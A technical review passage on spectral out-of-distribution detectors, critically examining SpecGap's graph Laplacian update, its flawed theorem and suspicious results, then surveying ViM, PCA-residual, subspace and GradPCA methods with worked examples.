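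Another difference is that Mondal and colleagues want a detector to flag familiar classes in an unfamiliar style, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a fault. When Zhang and colleagues added such images to the ID test data, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods on ImageNet-1K fell by more than 10 points. A detector can therefore rank first under one definition of OOD because of behaviour that lowers its score under the other.

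The abstract of *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* attributes the inconsistent results of activation-editing detectors to differences in activation distributions, and reports that scaling methods fail when the penultimate activations have not passed through a ReLU. RankFeat's suspected problem is nearly the opposite, since it arises when the features have just passed through a ReLU.

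RankOOD has a similar name to RankFeat but doesn't use matrix rank. It learns the usual order of the class logits for each predicted class and treats an unusual order as a sign of an OOD input. Denipitiyage and colleagues report that it ranks second on the near sets and third on the far sets, averaged over their three benchmarks. But RankOOD requires training a new classifier and fits part of its score on ID and OOD validation data, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of post hoc detectors.

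The OpenOOD v1.5 paper doesn't include RankWeight, so it provides no evidence for or against RankWeight's results. The best combination that Song and colleagues highlight for ImageNet-1K is RankWeight with ASH, which had an average FPR95 of 15.46% and an AUROC of 97.13%, slightly better than RankWeight with RankFeat. ASH is also the strongest post hoc method on OpenOOD's ResNet-50, so adding RankWeight to it there would be a natural first independent test, once it is clear how to turn the convolution weights into a matrix.

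## How does SpecGap use the eigenvalue gap of a graph?

SpecGap changes a graph network's features by an amount that depends on the gap between the two largest eigenvalues of the input graph's Laplacian. An existing detector then scores the changed features. Gu and colleagues report a higher AUROC in all 40 of their main comparisons, but these figures are hard to rely on. Ten of them equal an earlier method's published results multiplied by 1.03, and a four-node example contradicts the theorem meant to explain why the method works.

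### Graph networks and the Laplacian

A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. A graph neural network (GNN) stores a list of numbers, or features, for each node, and each layer updates a node's features using those of its neighbours. After the last layer, the readout step combines the features of all nodes into one vector for the whole graph, often by adding or averaging them. Graph-level OOD detection means deciding whether the whole graph comes from the training distribution.

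The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and zeros elsewhere. The degree matrix $D$ has each node's number of edges on its diagonal. The Laplacian is $L = D - A$. For a four-node star, in which a central node has an edge to each of three leaves, it is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $x$ assigns a number to each node, then

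$$x^T L x = \sum_{\text{edges } (i,j)} (x_i - x_j)^2.$$

Eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues therefore change more from a node to its neighbours. A constant vector doesn't change, so its eigenvalue is 0. The star's eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1 and 4, and the eigenvector for 4 is (3, −1, −1, −1), which changes sign between the centre and the leaves.

SpecGap uses the gap between the two largest Laplacian eigenvalues, $\Delta\lambda = \lambda_n - \lambda_{n-1}$, where $\lambda_1 \le \dots \le \lambda_n$. For the star, this gap is 3. The gap depends only on the input graph, not on the singular values of the network's features or on how the network was trained.

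### From a graph to a score

SpecGap has six steps:

1. Compute the Laplacian of the input graph.
2. Find its two largest eigenvalues and the unit eigenvector $u$ that belongs to the second-largest, $\lambda_{n-1}$.
3. Project the feature matrix $X$ onto this eigenvector: $v = X^T u$.
4. Update the features: $X' = X - \Delta\lambda \, u v^T$.
5. Run the rest of the network on $X'$ to get a vector for the whole graph.
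6. Score this vector with an existing detector.

Gu and colleagues use two detectors for the last step. SSD uses the Mahalanobis distance between the vector and the training vectors. LOF, the local outlier factor, compares the density of points around the vector with the density around its nearest neighbours. Both need stored vectors from ID graphs, which should go through the same update.

For step 2, Gu and colleagues use the Lanczos method. Like power iteration, it repeatedly multiplies a random starting vector by the matrix, here $L$, but it also makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. This produces a small matrix whose largest eigenvalues approximate those of $L$. Each multiplication takes little computation if the graph has few edges. Adding SpecGap to four graph detectors increased their running time by 15% to 17%.

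The Lanczos method can give the wrong gap when an eigenvalue is repeated, because in exact arithmetic it finds each distinct eigenvalue only once from a single starting vector. For example, the complete graph on four nodes, which has an edge between every pair, has eigenvalues 0, 4, 4 and 4. The method would return 4 and 0 as the two largest, giving a gap of 4 when the true gap is 0. Rounding errors or a restart may recover the missing copies. For molecules with a few dozen atoms, it is simpler to compute all the eigenvalues with a standard routine.

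### What the update does to the features

SpecGap follows the form of RankFeat, and Gu and colleagues describe $X$ as a $C \times HW$ matrix, as RankFeat does for images. But $u$ has one entry per node, so $X^T u$ is defined only if each row of $X$ represents a node. Their pseudo-code arranges the features this way.

Putting the formula for $v$ into the update gives

$$X' = (I - \Delta\lambda \, u u^T) X.$$

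The update multiplies the part of $X$ along $u$ by $1 - \Delta\lambda$ and leaves the rest unchanged. A gap of 0 leaves that part unchanged too, a gap of 1 removes it, and a gap of 2 reverses its sign. The star's gap of 3 reverses its sign and doubles its size. Gu and colleagues write that the update "effectively removes the influence" of the second-largest eigenvalue, but this is true only when the gap is close to 1.

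Suppose the star's nodes have one feature each, 5 at the centre and 4, 2 and 0 at the leaves. One eigenvector for $\lambda_{n-1} = 1$ is $(0, 1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The part of the features along it is (0, 1, −1, 0), and subtracting three times this vector gives (5, 1, 5, 0). But the eigenvalue 1 occurs twice, so $(0, 1, 0, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ is equally valid and gives (5, −2, 2, 6). For graphs like this, the result depends on which eigenvector the software returns.

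Both results add up to 11, as do the original features. This holds for every graph with $\lambda_{n-1} > 0$. Eigenvectors of $L$ with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, and the constant vector has eigenvalue 0, so the entries of $u$ add up to zero. Writing $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones, the sum over nodes is

$$\mathbf{1}^T X' = \mathbf{1}^T X - \Delta\lambda \, (\mathbf{1}^T u)\, v^T = \mathbf{1}^T X.$$

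If the readout adds or averages the features directly after the update, SpecGap has no effect. Gu and colleagues don't discuss this case, although they say they apply SpecGap to the final layer. An update at an earlier layer can still have an effect, because the later layers mix neighbouring features and apply nonlinear functions before the readout.

For the normalised Laplacian, $I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$, however, the eigenvector for eigenvalue 0 is generally not constant, so the entries of $u$ need not add up to zero. The eigenvalues of this matrix lie between 0 and 2 (*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, 2026, mathematical appendix).

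The normalised version also can't reverse a feature pattern if the graph has at least three nodes and every node has an edge. The $n$ eigenvalues then add up to $n$. The smallest is 0 and the largest is at most 2, so the other $n - 2$ add up to at least $n - 2$. The largest of these is therefore at least 1. This means the top gap is at most 1, so SpecGap can only weaken or remove the part along $u$.

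### Does a larger gap mean better connectivity?

Gu and colleagues write that a larger gap indicates better connectivity and faster spread of information through the graph. Small examples contradict this.

| Graph | Eigenvalues of $D - A$ | Top gap | Second-smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph on four nodes | 0, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Four-node star | 0, 1, 1, 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Star plus a separate fifth node | 0, 0, 1, 1, 4 | 3 | 0 |
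| Two separate four-node stars | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 |

The complete graph has every possible edge, but its top gap is 0. The star has a top gap of 3, even though removing its centre disconnects the remaining nodes. Adding a node with no edges to the star leaves the gap at 3.

The second-smallest eigenvalue measures a graph's connectivity and is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected. *When Design Rules Break* (2026) calls it by its usual name, algebraic connectivity. *TopoGuard* (2026), which detects attacks on document-retrieval systems, calls it the "spectral gap" and treats it as a stand-in for conductance, a measure of how hard it is to cut a graph in two. Gu and colleagues attribute these properties to the gap at the other end of the spectrum, perhaps because both quantities are called the spectral gap.

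The top gap is closer to a measure of whether one hub stands out. In any graph with an edge, the largest eigenvalue is at least one more than the highest degree. A single star has a large gap, but a graph made of two separate, identical stars has none because neither hub stands out. This fits Gu and colleagues' suggestion, in their appendix, that unusual hubs could push up the largest eigenvalue of OOD graphs. Whether OOD graphs have larger or smaller gaps also depends on the data. If ID graphs usually had one hub and OOD graphs had two similar ones, the OOD graphs would have smaller gaps.

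It is also unclear why the eigenvector for $\lambda_{n-1}$ should carry the important information, since its values usually change sharply between neighbouring nodes. *Evidential Spectrum-Aware Contrastive Learning for OOD Detection in Dynamic Graphs* (2025) cites earlier work finding that smooth patterns capture global properties such as connectivity, while sharply changing ones often reflect noise.

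Gu and colleagues report that the relative gap, $\Delta\lambda/\lambda_n$, was larger on average for OOD graphs in all five of their dataset pairs. In one pair, it averaged 0.143 for ID molecules from BZR and 0.261 for OOD molecules from COX2. They give only averages, so it is unclear how much the two groups overlap.

The SpecGap paper's plots are harder to accept as evidence. One shows largest eigenvalues between about 1.75 and 3, but the normalised Laplacian has none above 2. For $D - A$, the largest eigenvalue is at most 3 only if every connected part of the graph has three nodes or fewer, and a ring of six carbon atoms has a largest eigenvalue of 4. The plot therefore cannot show either Laplacian for ordinary molecules. Another panel shows the eigenvalues changing after SpecGap is applied, and a third plot shows gap ratios changing as the network trains. Both changes are impossible because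 the eigenvalues depend only on the graph, which neither SpecGap nor training alters.

### The theorem and the gap-only detector

Gu and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of what SpecGap does to OOD features. In the main text, they write that it moves these features closer to those of ID graphs, "potentially making them easier to detect". But SSD flags graphs that lie far from the training data, so moving OOD graphs closer should make them harder to detect. The theorem in their appendix has the opposite aim. It claims that SpecGap increases the average distance between ID and OOD features:

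$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X'_{\text{ID}} - X'_{\text{OOD}} \rVert_F \ge \mathbb{E}\,\lVert X_{\text{ID}} - X_{\text{OOD}} \rVert_F + \Gamma, \qquad \Gamma > 0.$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The main assumption is that, for some threshold $\tau$, ID gaps are rarely at or below $\tau$ and OOD gaps are rarely at or above it. A second assumption rules out extreme variation in the gaps.

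Gu and colleagues say they do not assume that either group has the larger gaps, but the first assumption requires most ID gaps to be larger than most OOD gaps. The average gaps they report, however, are larger for OOD graphs. They also describe a simple detector that uses only the gap and accepts a graph as ID if $\Delta\lambda > \tau$. If OOD graphs do have larger gaps, this rule would tend to accept them and reject ID graphs.

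Reversing the inequality would fix the rule. The corrected detector needs no neural network, so testing it would show how well the gap alone detects out-of-distribution graphs. Gu and colleagues don't report results for it.

The appendix only sketches the theorem's proof and refers to Appendix A for the full derivation, but Appendix A is a survey of related work. The sketch expands the squared distance into the original squared distance, a positive term and a cross term. It then assumes that the cross term cannot cancel the gain.

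A four-node example shows that it can. Suppose every ID graph is a path of four nodes, which has eigenvalues 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41 and a top gap of 1.41. Its eigenvector for the eigenvalue 2 is (1, −1, −1, 1)/2. Suppose also that every OOD graph is the complete graph on four nodes, which has a top gap of 0. Both assumptions hold, because any threshold between 0 and 1.41 separates the two groups and the gap is constant within each group.

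Suppose each node has one feature, with values (1, −1, −1, 1) along the path and 0 everywhere in the complete graph. The distance between the two sets of features is 2. SpecGap multiplies the path's features by 1 − 1.41 = −0.41 and leaves the zeros unchanged, so the distance falls to 0.83, although according to the theorem it should rise.

Even a correct version would have little bearing on detection. Subtracting one feature matrix from the other requires both graphs to have the same number of nodes, and the result depends on the arbitrary numbering of the nodes. A readout that adds the features could also erase any increase.

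### The reported results

The experiments use five pairs of datasets, with the ID set named first. BZR/COX2, TOX21/SIDER and BBBP/BACE contain molecules, ENZYMES/PROTEIN contains protein data, and IMDBM/IMDBB contains social networks. The network trains on 80% of the ID graphs. The other 20% are split equally between validation and testing, and each part gets an equal number of OOD graphs.

Gu and colleagues tested four networks. GCL and JOAO are trained without labels to produce similar vectors for altered copies of the same graph. GIN and PPGN are trained with labels. Each network was tested on five dataset pairs with two scores, SSD and LOF, for a total of 40 comparisons. The table shows the results for GCL with SSD, in percent.

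| ID/OOD pair | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES/PROTEIN | 62.97 | 75.24 | 93.33 | 74.77 |
| IMDBM/IMDBB | 80.52 | 85.52 | 38.67 | 32.43 |
| BZR/COX2 | 75.00 | 98.56 | 47.50 | 12.69 |
| TOX21/SIDER | 68.04 | 73.41 | 90.42 | 75.74 |
| BBBP/BACE | 77.07 | 82.46 | 71.92 | 51.26 |

AUROC rose in all 40 comparisons, and FPR95 fell in 38. The two exceptions both used PPGN on BZR/COX2, where FPR95 rose from 65.00% to 76.14% with SSD and from 80.00% to 80.37% with LOF.

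Some of the largest gains were for detectors that had been worse than chance. On BZR/COX2, the AUROC of GCL with LOF rose from 34.69% to 67.25%. Reversing the sign of the original score would have given almost the same improvement, to 65.31%, but one would need OOD examples to know that the sign was wrong.

### Results that differ by a fixed factor

AAGOD is an earlier graph detector that learns new edge weights to emphasise patterns in the ID data. *A Data-centric Framework to Endow Graph Neural Networks with Out-Of-Distribution Detection Ability* introduced it, and Gu and colleagues took the SSD and LOF scores from the same paper. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists AAGOD's published AUROCs for GIN. The table shows them beside the SpecGap results for the same network and scores.

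| ID/OOD pair | AAGOD, SSD | SpecGap, SSD | AAGOD, LOF | SpecGap, LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES/PROTEIN | 66.22 | 68.21 | 65.89 | 67.87 |
| IMDBM/IMDBB | 59.00 | 60.77 | 62.70 | 64.58 |
| BZR/COX2 | 76.75 | 79.05 | 76.00 | 78.28 |
| TOX21/SIDER | 64.26 | 66.19 | 57.59 | 59.32 |
| BBBP/BACE | 67.80 | 69.83 | 57.13 | 58.84 |

In all ten cases, the SpecGap result is the AAGOD result multiplied by 1.03 and rounded to two decimals. For example, 59.00 × 1.03 = 60.77. Separate experiments with two different methods would almost never produce the same ratio ten times.

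The FPR95 results on BZR/COX2 have a similar pattern. All eight values before SpecGap are multiples of 2.5%, as expected from a test set with 40 graphs of each kind, but none of the eight values after SpecGap is. Averaging over several training runs could explain that, but seven of the eight equal 0.846 times a multiple of 2.5. For example, 12.69 is 15 × 0.846, and 76.14 is 90 × 0.846. Multiplying by 0.846 is a 15.4% reduction, the same reduction in average FPR95 that Gu and colleagues claim over the previous best method.

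The supplementary SpecGap results for graph transformers include impossible combinations of AUROC and FPR95. For one unsupervised network on ENZYMES/PROTEIN, the reported values before applying SpecGap are an AUROC of 70.1% and an FPR95 of 24.2%. At that FPR95, 95% of ID graphs score above 75.8% of OOD graphs, so at least 0.95 × 75.8% = 72.0% of ID-OOD pairs are in the right order. AUROC is the share of pairs in the right order, so it cannot be 70.1%.

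None of this shows how the numbers came about, and they may have come from a mistake in preparing the tables. Either way, the results shouldn't count as evidence that SpecGap works until someone reproduces them from code or from the scores of individual graphs.

### Which version did the ablations test?

The ablations raise the same doubts, but they help identify which version of SpecGap the main results refer to. Most of the ablations use GCL with SSD on ENZYMES/PROTEIN, where the AUROC without SpecGap is 62.97%. The comparison of Laplacians uses BZR/COX2, where the AUROC without SpecGap is 75.00%.

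| What varies | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Layer | After layer 1: 75.24; layer 2: 73.18; layer 3: 71.95; output layer: 70.62 |
| Form of the gap | Simple subtraction: 68.35; relative difference: 71.56; scaled subtraction: 75.24 |
| Way of changing the features | Concatenation: 69.83; multiplication: 72.61; subtraction: 75.24 |
| Laplacian (BZR/COX2) | $D - A$: 95.82; normalised: 98.56; signless ($D + A$): 94.17 |

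The SpecGap paper is inconsistent about where SpecGap is applied, and each location makes it a different method. In the experimental setup, SpecGap acts on the final layer. In the pseudo-code, it acts on the initial node features, before any layer. But the main result of 75.24% matches the ablation for the first layer. If the setup were right, the main result should have been 71.95% or 70.62%.

The definition of the Laplacian has the same problem. Gu and colleagues define it as $D - A$, and repeat this in the appendix, but their main result of 98.56% comes from the normalised version. They say the normalised version works better because it is less sensitive to graph size. Another possible reason is that the normalised gap never exceeds 1 on ordinary graphs, so the update cannot reverse or amplify anything.

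The gain after layer 3 also needs an explanation. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a GCL network whose last layer feeds directly into the readout. If the readout adds or averages the features and the Laplacian is $D - A$, the AUROC should have stayed at 62.97%. The reported 71.95% is possible only with a different Laplacian or another operation before the readout. It is also unclear what applying SpecGap at the "output layer" means, because the features no longer have one row per node after the readout.

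The row on the form of the gap is also confusing. Gu and colleagues give "simple subtraction" as $\lambda_n - \lambda_{n-1}$, the same factor SpecGap uses, but list the two as separate methods with results almost 7 points apart.

A more useful ablation replaced $u$ with a random direction, using JOAO on IMDBM/IMDBB. The AUROC was 80.40% without SpecGap, 81.23% with a random direction and 84.45% with the eigenvector. If these figures are sound, most of the gain depends on the graph's own eigenvector. The experiments don't include a version that replaces $\Delta\lambda$ with the same factor for every graph, so they can't show that the gap matters. Weakening one sharply changing pattern by a fixed amount might work just as well.

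The scores for the chosen settings exactly match the main test results, so Gu and colleagues seem to have compared these options on the test graphs. Doing so would favour the chosen version even if every number were correct.

### Code and later comparisons

Gu and colleagues still say in the conference proceedings that they will release their code "upon acceptance", and there appears to be no public repository.

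Two papers from 2026 use the same five dataset pairs but don't compare their methods with SpecGap. Yang and colleagues introduce DGP, which gives a trained network two reweighted copies of each graph, one emphasising patterns that distinguish the ID classes and the other patterns that all ID graphs share. Hou and colleagues introduce BaCa, which adjusts scores during testing by comparing each graph with stored examples near the boundary between ID and OOD. The table gives AUROC in percent, and the AAGOD results are those reported by Yang and colleagues.

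| ID/OOD pair | SpecGap (GCL, SSD) | AAGOD (GCL) | DGP (GCL) | BaCa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES/PROTEIN | 75.24 | 73.76 | 75.22 | 67.10 |
| IMDBM/IMDBB | 85.52 | 83.84 | 85.05 | 80.93 |
| BZR/COX2 | 98.56 | 97.31 | 98.25 | 94.23 |
| TOX21/SIDER | 73.41 | 71.27 | 86.04 | 69.82 |
| BBBP/BACE | 82.46 | 80.64 | 81.08 | 93.11 |

Even at face value, SpecGap's leads over DGP are small, and it is well behind DGP on TOX21/SIDER and well behind BaCa on BBBP/BACE. Its gain on BZR/COX2, from 75.00% to 98.56%, also depends on a low baseline. Yang and colleagues report 83.56% for unmodified GCL on this pair, and Hou and colleagues list 83.64% with a standard deviation of 6 points. With either figure as the baseline, the gain would be about 15 points instead of almost 24.

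A lead of one or two AUROC points means little in this field, because evaluation choices can change scores by more than that. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) examined 12 detectors of anomalous graphs. Their average AUROC was 5.66 points higher when researchers used test labels to choose the training checkpoint and tuned the settings for each dataset than when they did neither.

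A proper test of SpecGap would need little computation or new code because the graphs are small and AAGOD's public code already includes the SSD score. The test would apply the update after the first layer with the normalised Laplacian and compare it with a fixed factor, a random direction and the corrected gap-only detector over several training runs.

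## Which other detectors use singular values or subspaces?

Most other spectral detectors decompose a matrix built from the training data or from the network's weights, then compare new inputs with the result. RankFeat and SpecGap instead compute a spectrum for each new input. In methods that use training data, the largest components describe what normal inputs have in common, so these methods treat anything outside them as suspicious. This is almost the reverse of RankFeat's premise that the largest component of an OOD image's features is the problem.

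### PCA residuals and ViM

The feature vectors of ID images tend to lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace of the feature space. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds this subspace from the leading eigenvectors of the training features' covariance. Any new feature vector splits into a part inside the subspace and a perpendicular residual, and a long residual suggests an OOD input.

For example, suppose four ID images have feature vectors (5, 5), (−5, −5), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The sum of their outer products is the matrix with rows (52, 48) and (48, 52), which has eigenvalues 100 and 4. PCA with one component keeps the direction (1, 1) and drops (1, −1). A new vector (4, 2) splits into (3, 3) and a residual of (1, −1), which has length 1.41, the same as for two of the ID images. The vector (3, −3) is all residual and has length 4.24, so it looks OOD. But (50, 50) has no residual, although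 it is ten times as far from the origin as the farthest ID vectors.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) used this kind of residual, also called the reconstruction error, as an OOD score. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combined it with the logits, which add information about which class an image resembles. The residual can capture differences in features that the logits miss, because a head that turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits has at least 1,048 directions in feature space that don't affect its output.

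ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, has four steps:

1. Shift the feature vectors so that the head's bias terms disappear.
2. Find the main subspace from 200,000 training images. For a network with 2,048 features, this subspace has 1,000 dimensions.
3. Compute the residual's length $r$ for a new image and multiply it by a constant $\alpha$. This constant makes the average of $\alpha r$ over the training images equal to their average largest logit.
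4. Treat $\alpha r$ as the logit of an extra "OOD" class, and use the softmax probability of that class as the OOD score.

With the sign chosen so that ID inputs score higher, ranking images by ViM is the same as ranking them by

$$S(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{Q} \exp f_k(x) - \alpha r(x),$$

which is the energy score minus the scaled residual. Suppose $\alpha = 2$ and a typical ID image has an energy score of 10 and a residual of 5, so its ViM score is 0. An OOD image with an energy score of 12 and a residual of 9 gets −6. Another with an energy score of 4 and an ordinary residual of 5 also gets −6. The energy score alone would miss the first, and the residual alone would miss the second.

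Wang and colleagues tested ViM on a BiT-S ResNetv2-101, the type of network used in RankFeat's main experiment. The table gives AUROC in percent. ImageNet-O is a set of images that other researchers selected because they fool OOD detectors.

| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.77 | 81.09 | 84.47 | 63.59 | 78.48 |
| Residual | 80.58 | 97.66 | 76.76 | 81.57 | 84.14 |
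| Mahalanobis | 83.10 | 97.33 | 85.70 | 80.37 | 86.62 |
| ViM | 91.54 | 98.92 | 89.30 | 83.87 | 90.91 |

ViM beat both of the scores it combines on every dataset. It did less well on iNaturalist, where two other detectors had higher AUROCs. The average residual there was 4.65, compared with 8.16 on Textures, so the residual contributed less.

ViM seems to do better on Textures and RankFeat on iNaturalist. ViM's FPR95 was 4.69% on Textures and 55.71% on iNaturalist, while two-block RankFeat had 37.29% and 41.31%. These figures come from separate experiments that are not strictly comparable, since the energy score's FPR95 on iNaturalist was 74.98% in one and 64.91% in the other. But the difference on Textures is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

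Results on Textures may overstate ViM's performance, however. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that a particular detector can more easily exploit an OOD set with a narrow theme. They also found that many images in commonly used versions of SUN and Places were indistinguishable from ID images, which is a concern for any detector tested on those sets.

ViM had the highest average AUROC on all six networks tested. Its FPR95 was less consistent. On the transformer DeiT, it averaged 69.95%, worse than the softmax baseline's 66.43%.

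### Other ways to choose the subspace

PCA keeps the directions in which training features vary most, which may not be the directions that separate classes. *WDiscOOD* (2023) uses class labels to find a subspace that separates them. In that subspace, it measures the distance to the nearest class centre. In the remaining directions, where the classes overlap, it measures the distance to the centre of all the training data. The score is a weighted sum of the two distances.

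*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) trains the network with extra images that stand in for OOD inputs. It learns one subspace for ID features and another for these outliers, then uses reconstruction errors for detection. During training, it penalises overlap between the two subspaces with

$$\lVert U_{\text{in}}^T U_{\text{aux}} \rVert_F^2,$$

where the columns of each $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace. If each subspace is a single line and the lines meet at 60 degrees, the penalty is $\cos^2 60° = 0.25$. It is zero if they are perpendicular. Unlike ViM, this method needs both retraining and auxiliary outliers, and its results may depend on how well those outliers resemble the OOD inputs it meets later.

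### One line for each class

Zaeemzadeh, Bisagno and colleagues used first singular vectors before RankFeat did, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Union of 1-Dimensional Subspaces* (2021). They trained the network so that the features of each class lie close to a single line through the origin, and the lines for different classes are perpendicular. To do this, they fixed the head's class vectors in perpendicular directions and replaced the logits with the absolute cosine between the feature vector and each class vector.

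After training, they stack the features of each class into a matrix and compute its first singular vector. A new input's score is its smallest angle to any of these vectors:

$$\phi(x) = \min_l \arccos \frac{|x^T v_1^{(l)}|}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

A large angle between the input's feature vector $x$ and the first singular vector $v_1^{(l)}$ of every class $l$ suggests an OOD input. If two classes lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), a feature vector of (10, 0.2) is 1.1 degrees from the first line, while (5, 5) is 45 degrees from both. About 98% of CIFAR-10 images had angles below 2 degrees. The final detector samples 50 versions of the network's weights and checks how often the angle falls below a threshold.

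A large first singular value is helpful here because it makes the class direction stable. For a matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, a small disturbance can turn the first eigenvector by an amount that is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j \ne 1} \frac{1}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_j)^2}}.$$

This factor is 1/96 for eigenvalues of 100 and 4 but 1 for eigenvalues of 5 and 4, so the same disturbance could turn the direction almost a hundred times as far in the second case. The matrix contains many images of one class, so a dominant component means that those images share one main pattern. In RankFeat's matrix, a dominant component means that one pattern recurs across positions in a single image.

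Only experiments can show whether OOD features lie away from the lines that the network has learned to push its outputs towards. Zaeemzadeh and colleagues argue that a random vector in a high-dimensional space has zero probability of lying exactly on a given line, but OOD features come from this same network, so they aren't random vectors.

On CIFAR-10, with resized Tiny ImageNet images as OOD data, the method had an FPR95 of 7.6%, compared with 45.6% for the softmax baseline. A Mahalanobis detector tuned on some OOD images had a higher F1 score than the method in all eight image comparisons.

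An ablation on the same pair of datasets suggests that perpendicular class lines contribute little on their own. Scoring by angle gave an AUROC of 95.2% with an ordinary network and 95.9% with perpendicular lines. Sampling the weights raised these figures to 96.3% and 98.5%, so most of the gain required both changes. On HMDB, a dataset of human action videos, the method raised AUROC from 59.7% to 61.9% but also raised FPR95 from 82.0% to 84.5%.

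### GradPCA: directions in gradient space

GradPCA, by Seleznova and colleagues, applies PCA to an input's gradient (the sensitivity of one network output to each parameter) instead of its features. It relies on an observation called neural tangent kernel (NTK) alignment. In well-trained classifiers, inputs of the same class tend to have similar gradients, while those from different classes are only weakly related. ID gradients therefore lie close to a subspace with about as many dimensions as there are classes.

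Before deployment, GradPCA computes the average gradient of each class, subtracts the overall average, and finds the principal directions of these class averages. It can compute the directions from a matrix of inner products between the class averages, which is only 1,000 × 1,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A full covariance matrix would have a row and column for every parameter. By default, the method keeps enough directions to cover 99% of the variance and uses only the parameters of the last hidden layer.

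For a new input, GradPCA computes the centred gradient $\bar g(x)$ and measures how much of its length lies in the chosen subspace:

$$s(x) = \frac{\lVert P \bar g(x) \rVert}{\lVert \bar g(x) \rVert},$$

where $P$ projects onto the subspace. Low values suggest an OOD input.

Suppose a network has three parameters and two classes, with average gradients (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). The overall average is (2, 2, 0), and the only principal direction is (1, −1, 0). An input with gradient (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a centred gradient of (1.5, −1.5, 0.5) and scores 0.97. An input with gradient (2.5, 1.5, 2) has a centred gradient of (0.5, −0.5, 2) and scores 0.33. Doubling either centred gradient would double ViM's residual but leave this score unchanged, because the score measures an angle.

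Seleznova and colleagues say in one place that the default output to differentiate is the largest logit, and in another that it is the average of all logits. Anyone reproducing the results would need to check the code.

### Why the guarantee runs one way

GradPCA comes with a theorem that applies to any feature map $h$, such as a network's gradients or activations. Let

$$S = \mathbb{E}[h(X)h(X)^T]$$

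be the average over the ID distribution, which Seleznova and colleagues call the covariance matrix. Its range is the subspace that ID features span. If $h(x)$ has any component outside this range, and $h$ is continuous at $x$, then $x$ is guaranteed to be OOD.

To see why, take a direction $u$ perpendicular to the range. Then $Su = 0$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[(u^T h(X))^2] = u^T S u = 0.$$

If the average of $(u^T h)^2$ over ID inputs is zero, then $u^T h$ is zero for almost all ID inputs. If $u^T h(x)$ is non-zero for some input $x$, then by continuity it is also non-zero for all inputs sufficiently close to $x$. Those inputs therefore have zero probability under the ID distribution, so $x$ is outside its support.

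The reverse doesn't hold. An OOD input can also have features inside the range, so a perfect score under this theorem isn't evidence that an input is ID. Suppose the ID features are always either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0). Their range is the plane where the third coordinate is zero. A feature vector of (1, 0, 0.1) must then come from an OOD input, but the theorem doesn't certify (500, −300, 0) as OOD, even though it is far from both ID vectors.

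The guarantee is useless if $S$ has full rank, because the range of $S$ is then the entire feature space, every input scores 1, and the detector can't identify any OOD input. Seleznova and colleagues say that this rules out spectral detection from logits, since the logits of ID images span all the available dimensions. Even a tiny nonzero eigenvalue adds to the rank, so a 2 × 2 covariance with eigenvalues 100 and 0.0001 has full rank. In practice, PCA would drop the second direction, but an ID input could still have a component there, so a flagged input would no longer be certain to be OOD.

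### What changes when the covariance is an estimate

The true covariance is unknown, and the simple theorem no longer holds when a sample covariance replaces it. For example, two training vectors in a three-dimensional space span at most a plane. A third ID vector will usually have a component outside that plane, so a detector that treated any such component as proof that an input is OOD would wrongly reject it. The problem is severe for gradients, which can have far more entries than there are training images.

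A second theorem allows for this error. It assumes that the true covariance has rank $C$ and that its estimate $\hat S$ differs from it by at most $\epsilon$ in spectral norm, the largest singular value of the difference. Let $\lambda_C$ be the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the true covariance. An input is then certainly OOD if the share of its squared length inside the estimated subspace satisfies

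$$\frac{\lVert \hat P_C h(x) \rVert^2}{\lVert h(x) \rVert^2} < 1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{\lambda_C - \epsilon}.$$

With $\lambda_C = 1$, the share must be below 0.98 when $\epsilon = 0.01$ and below 0.78 when $\epsilon = 0.1$. Once $\epsilon$ reaches a third of $\lambda_C$, the right-hand side is zero and the theorem can't certify any input.

Using this theorem requires values for $\epsilon$ and $\lambda_C$, which depend on the unknown true covariance. GradPCA also replaces individual gradients with class averages, which leaves out the variation within each class, and that variation adds to $\epsilon$. If the variation extends in every direction, even slightly, the assumption of rank $C$ fails. The theorems explain why the method could work, but an ordinary threshold on its score doesn't provide a certificate.

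### GradPCA's results depend on the network

Seleznova and colleagues report that GradPCA had the best average performance over six combinations of dataset and network. With a CIFAR-100 network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, however, CoRP, a detector that applies kernel PCA to activations, had a higher average AUROC than GradPCA (95.38% compared with 94.01%).

The ImageNet results differed considerably between a ResNetv2-101 pretrained on ImageNet-21K and a ResNetv2-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K. Another method for comparison is DICE, which ignores less important weights in the head.

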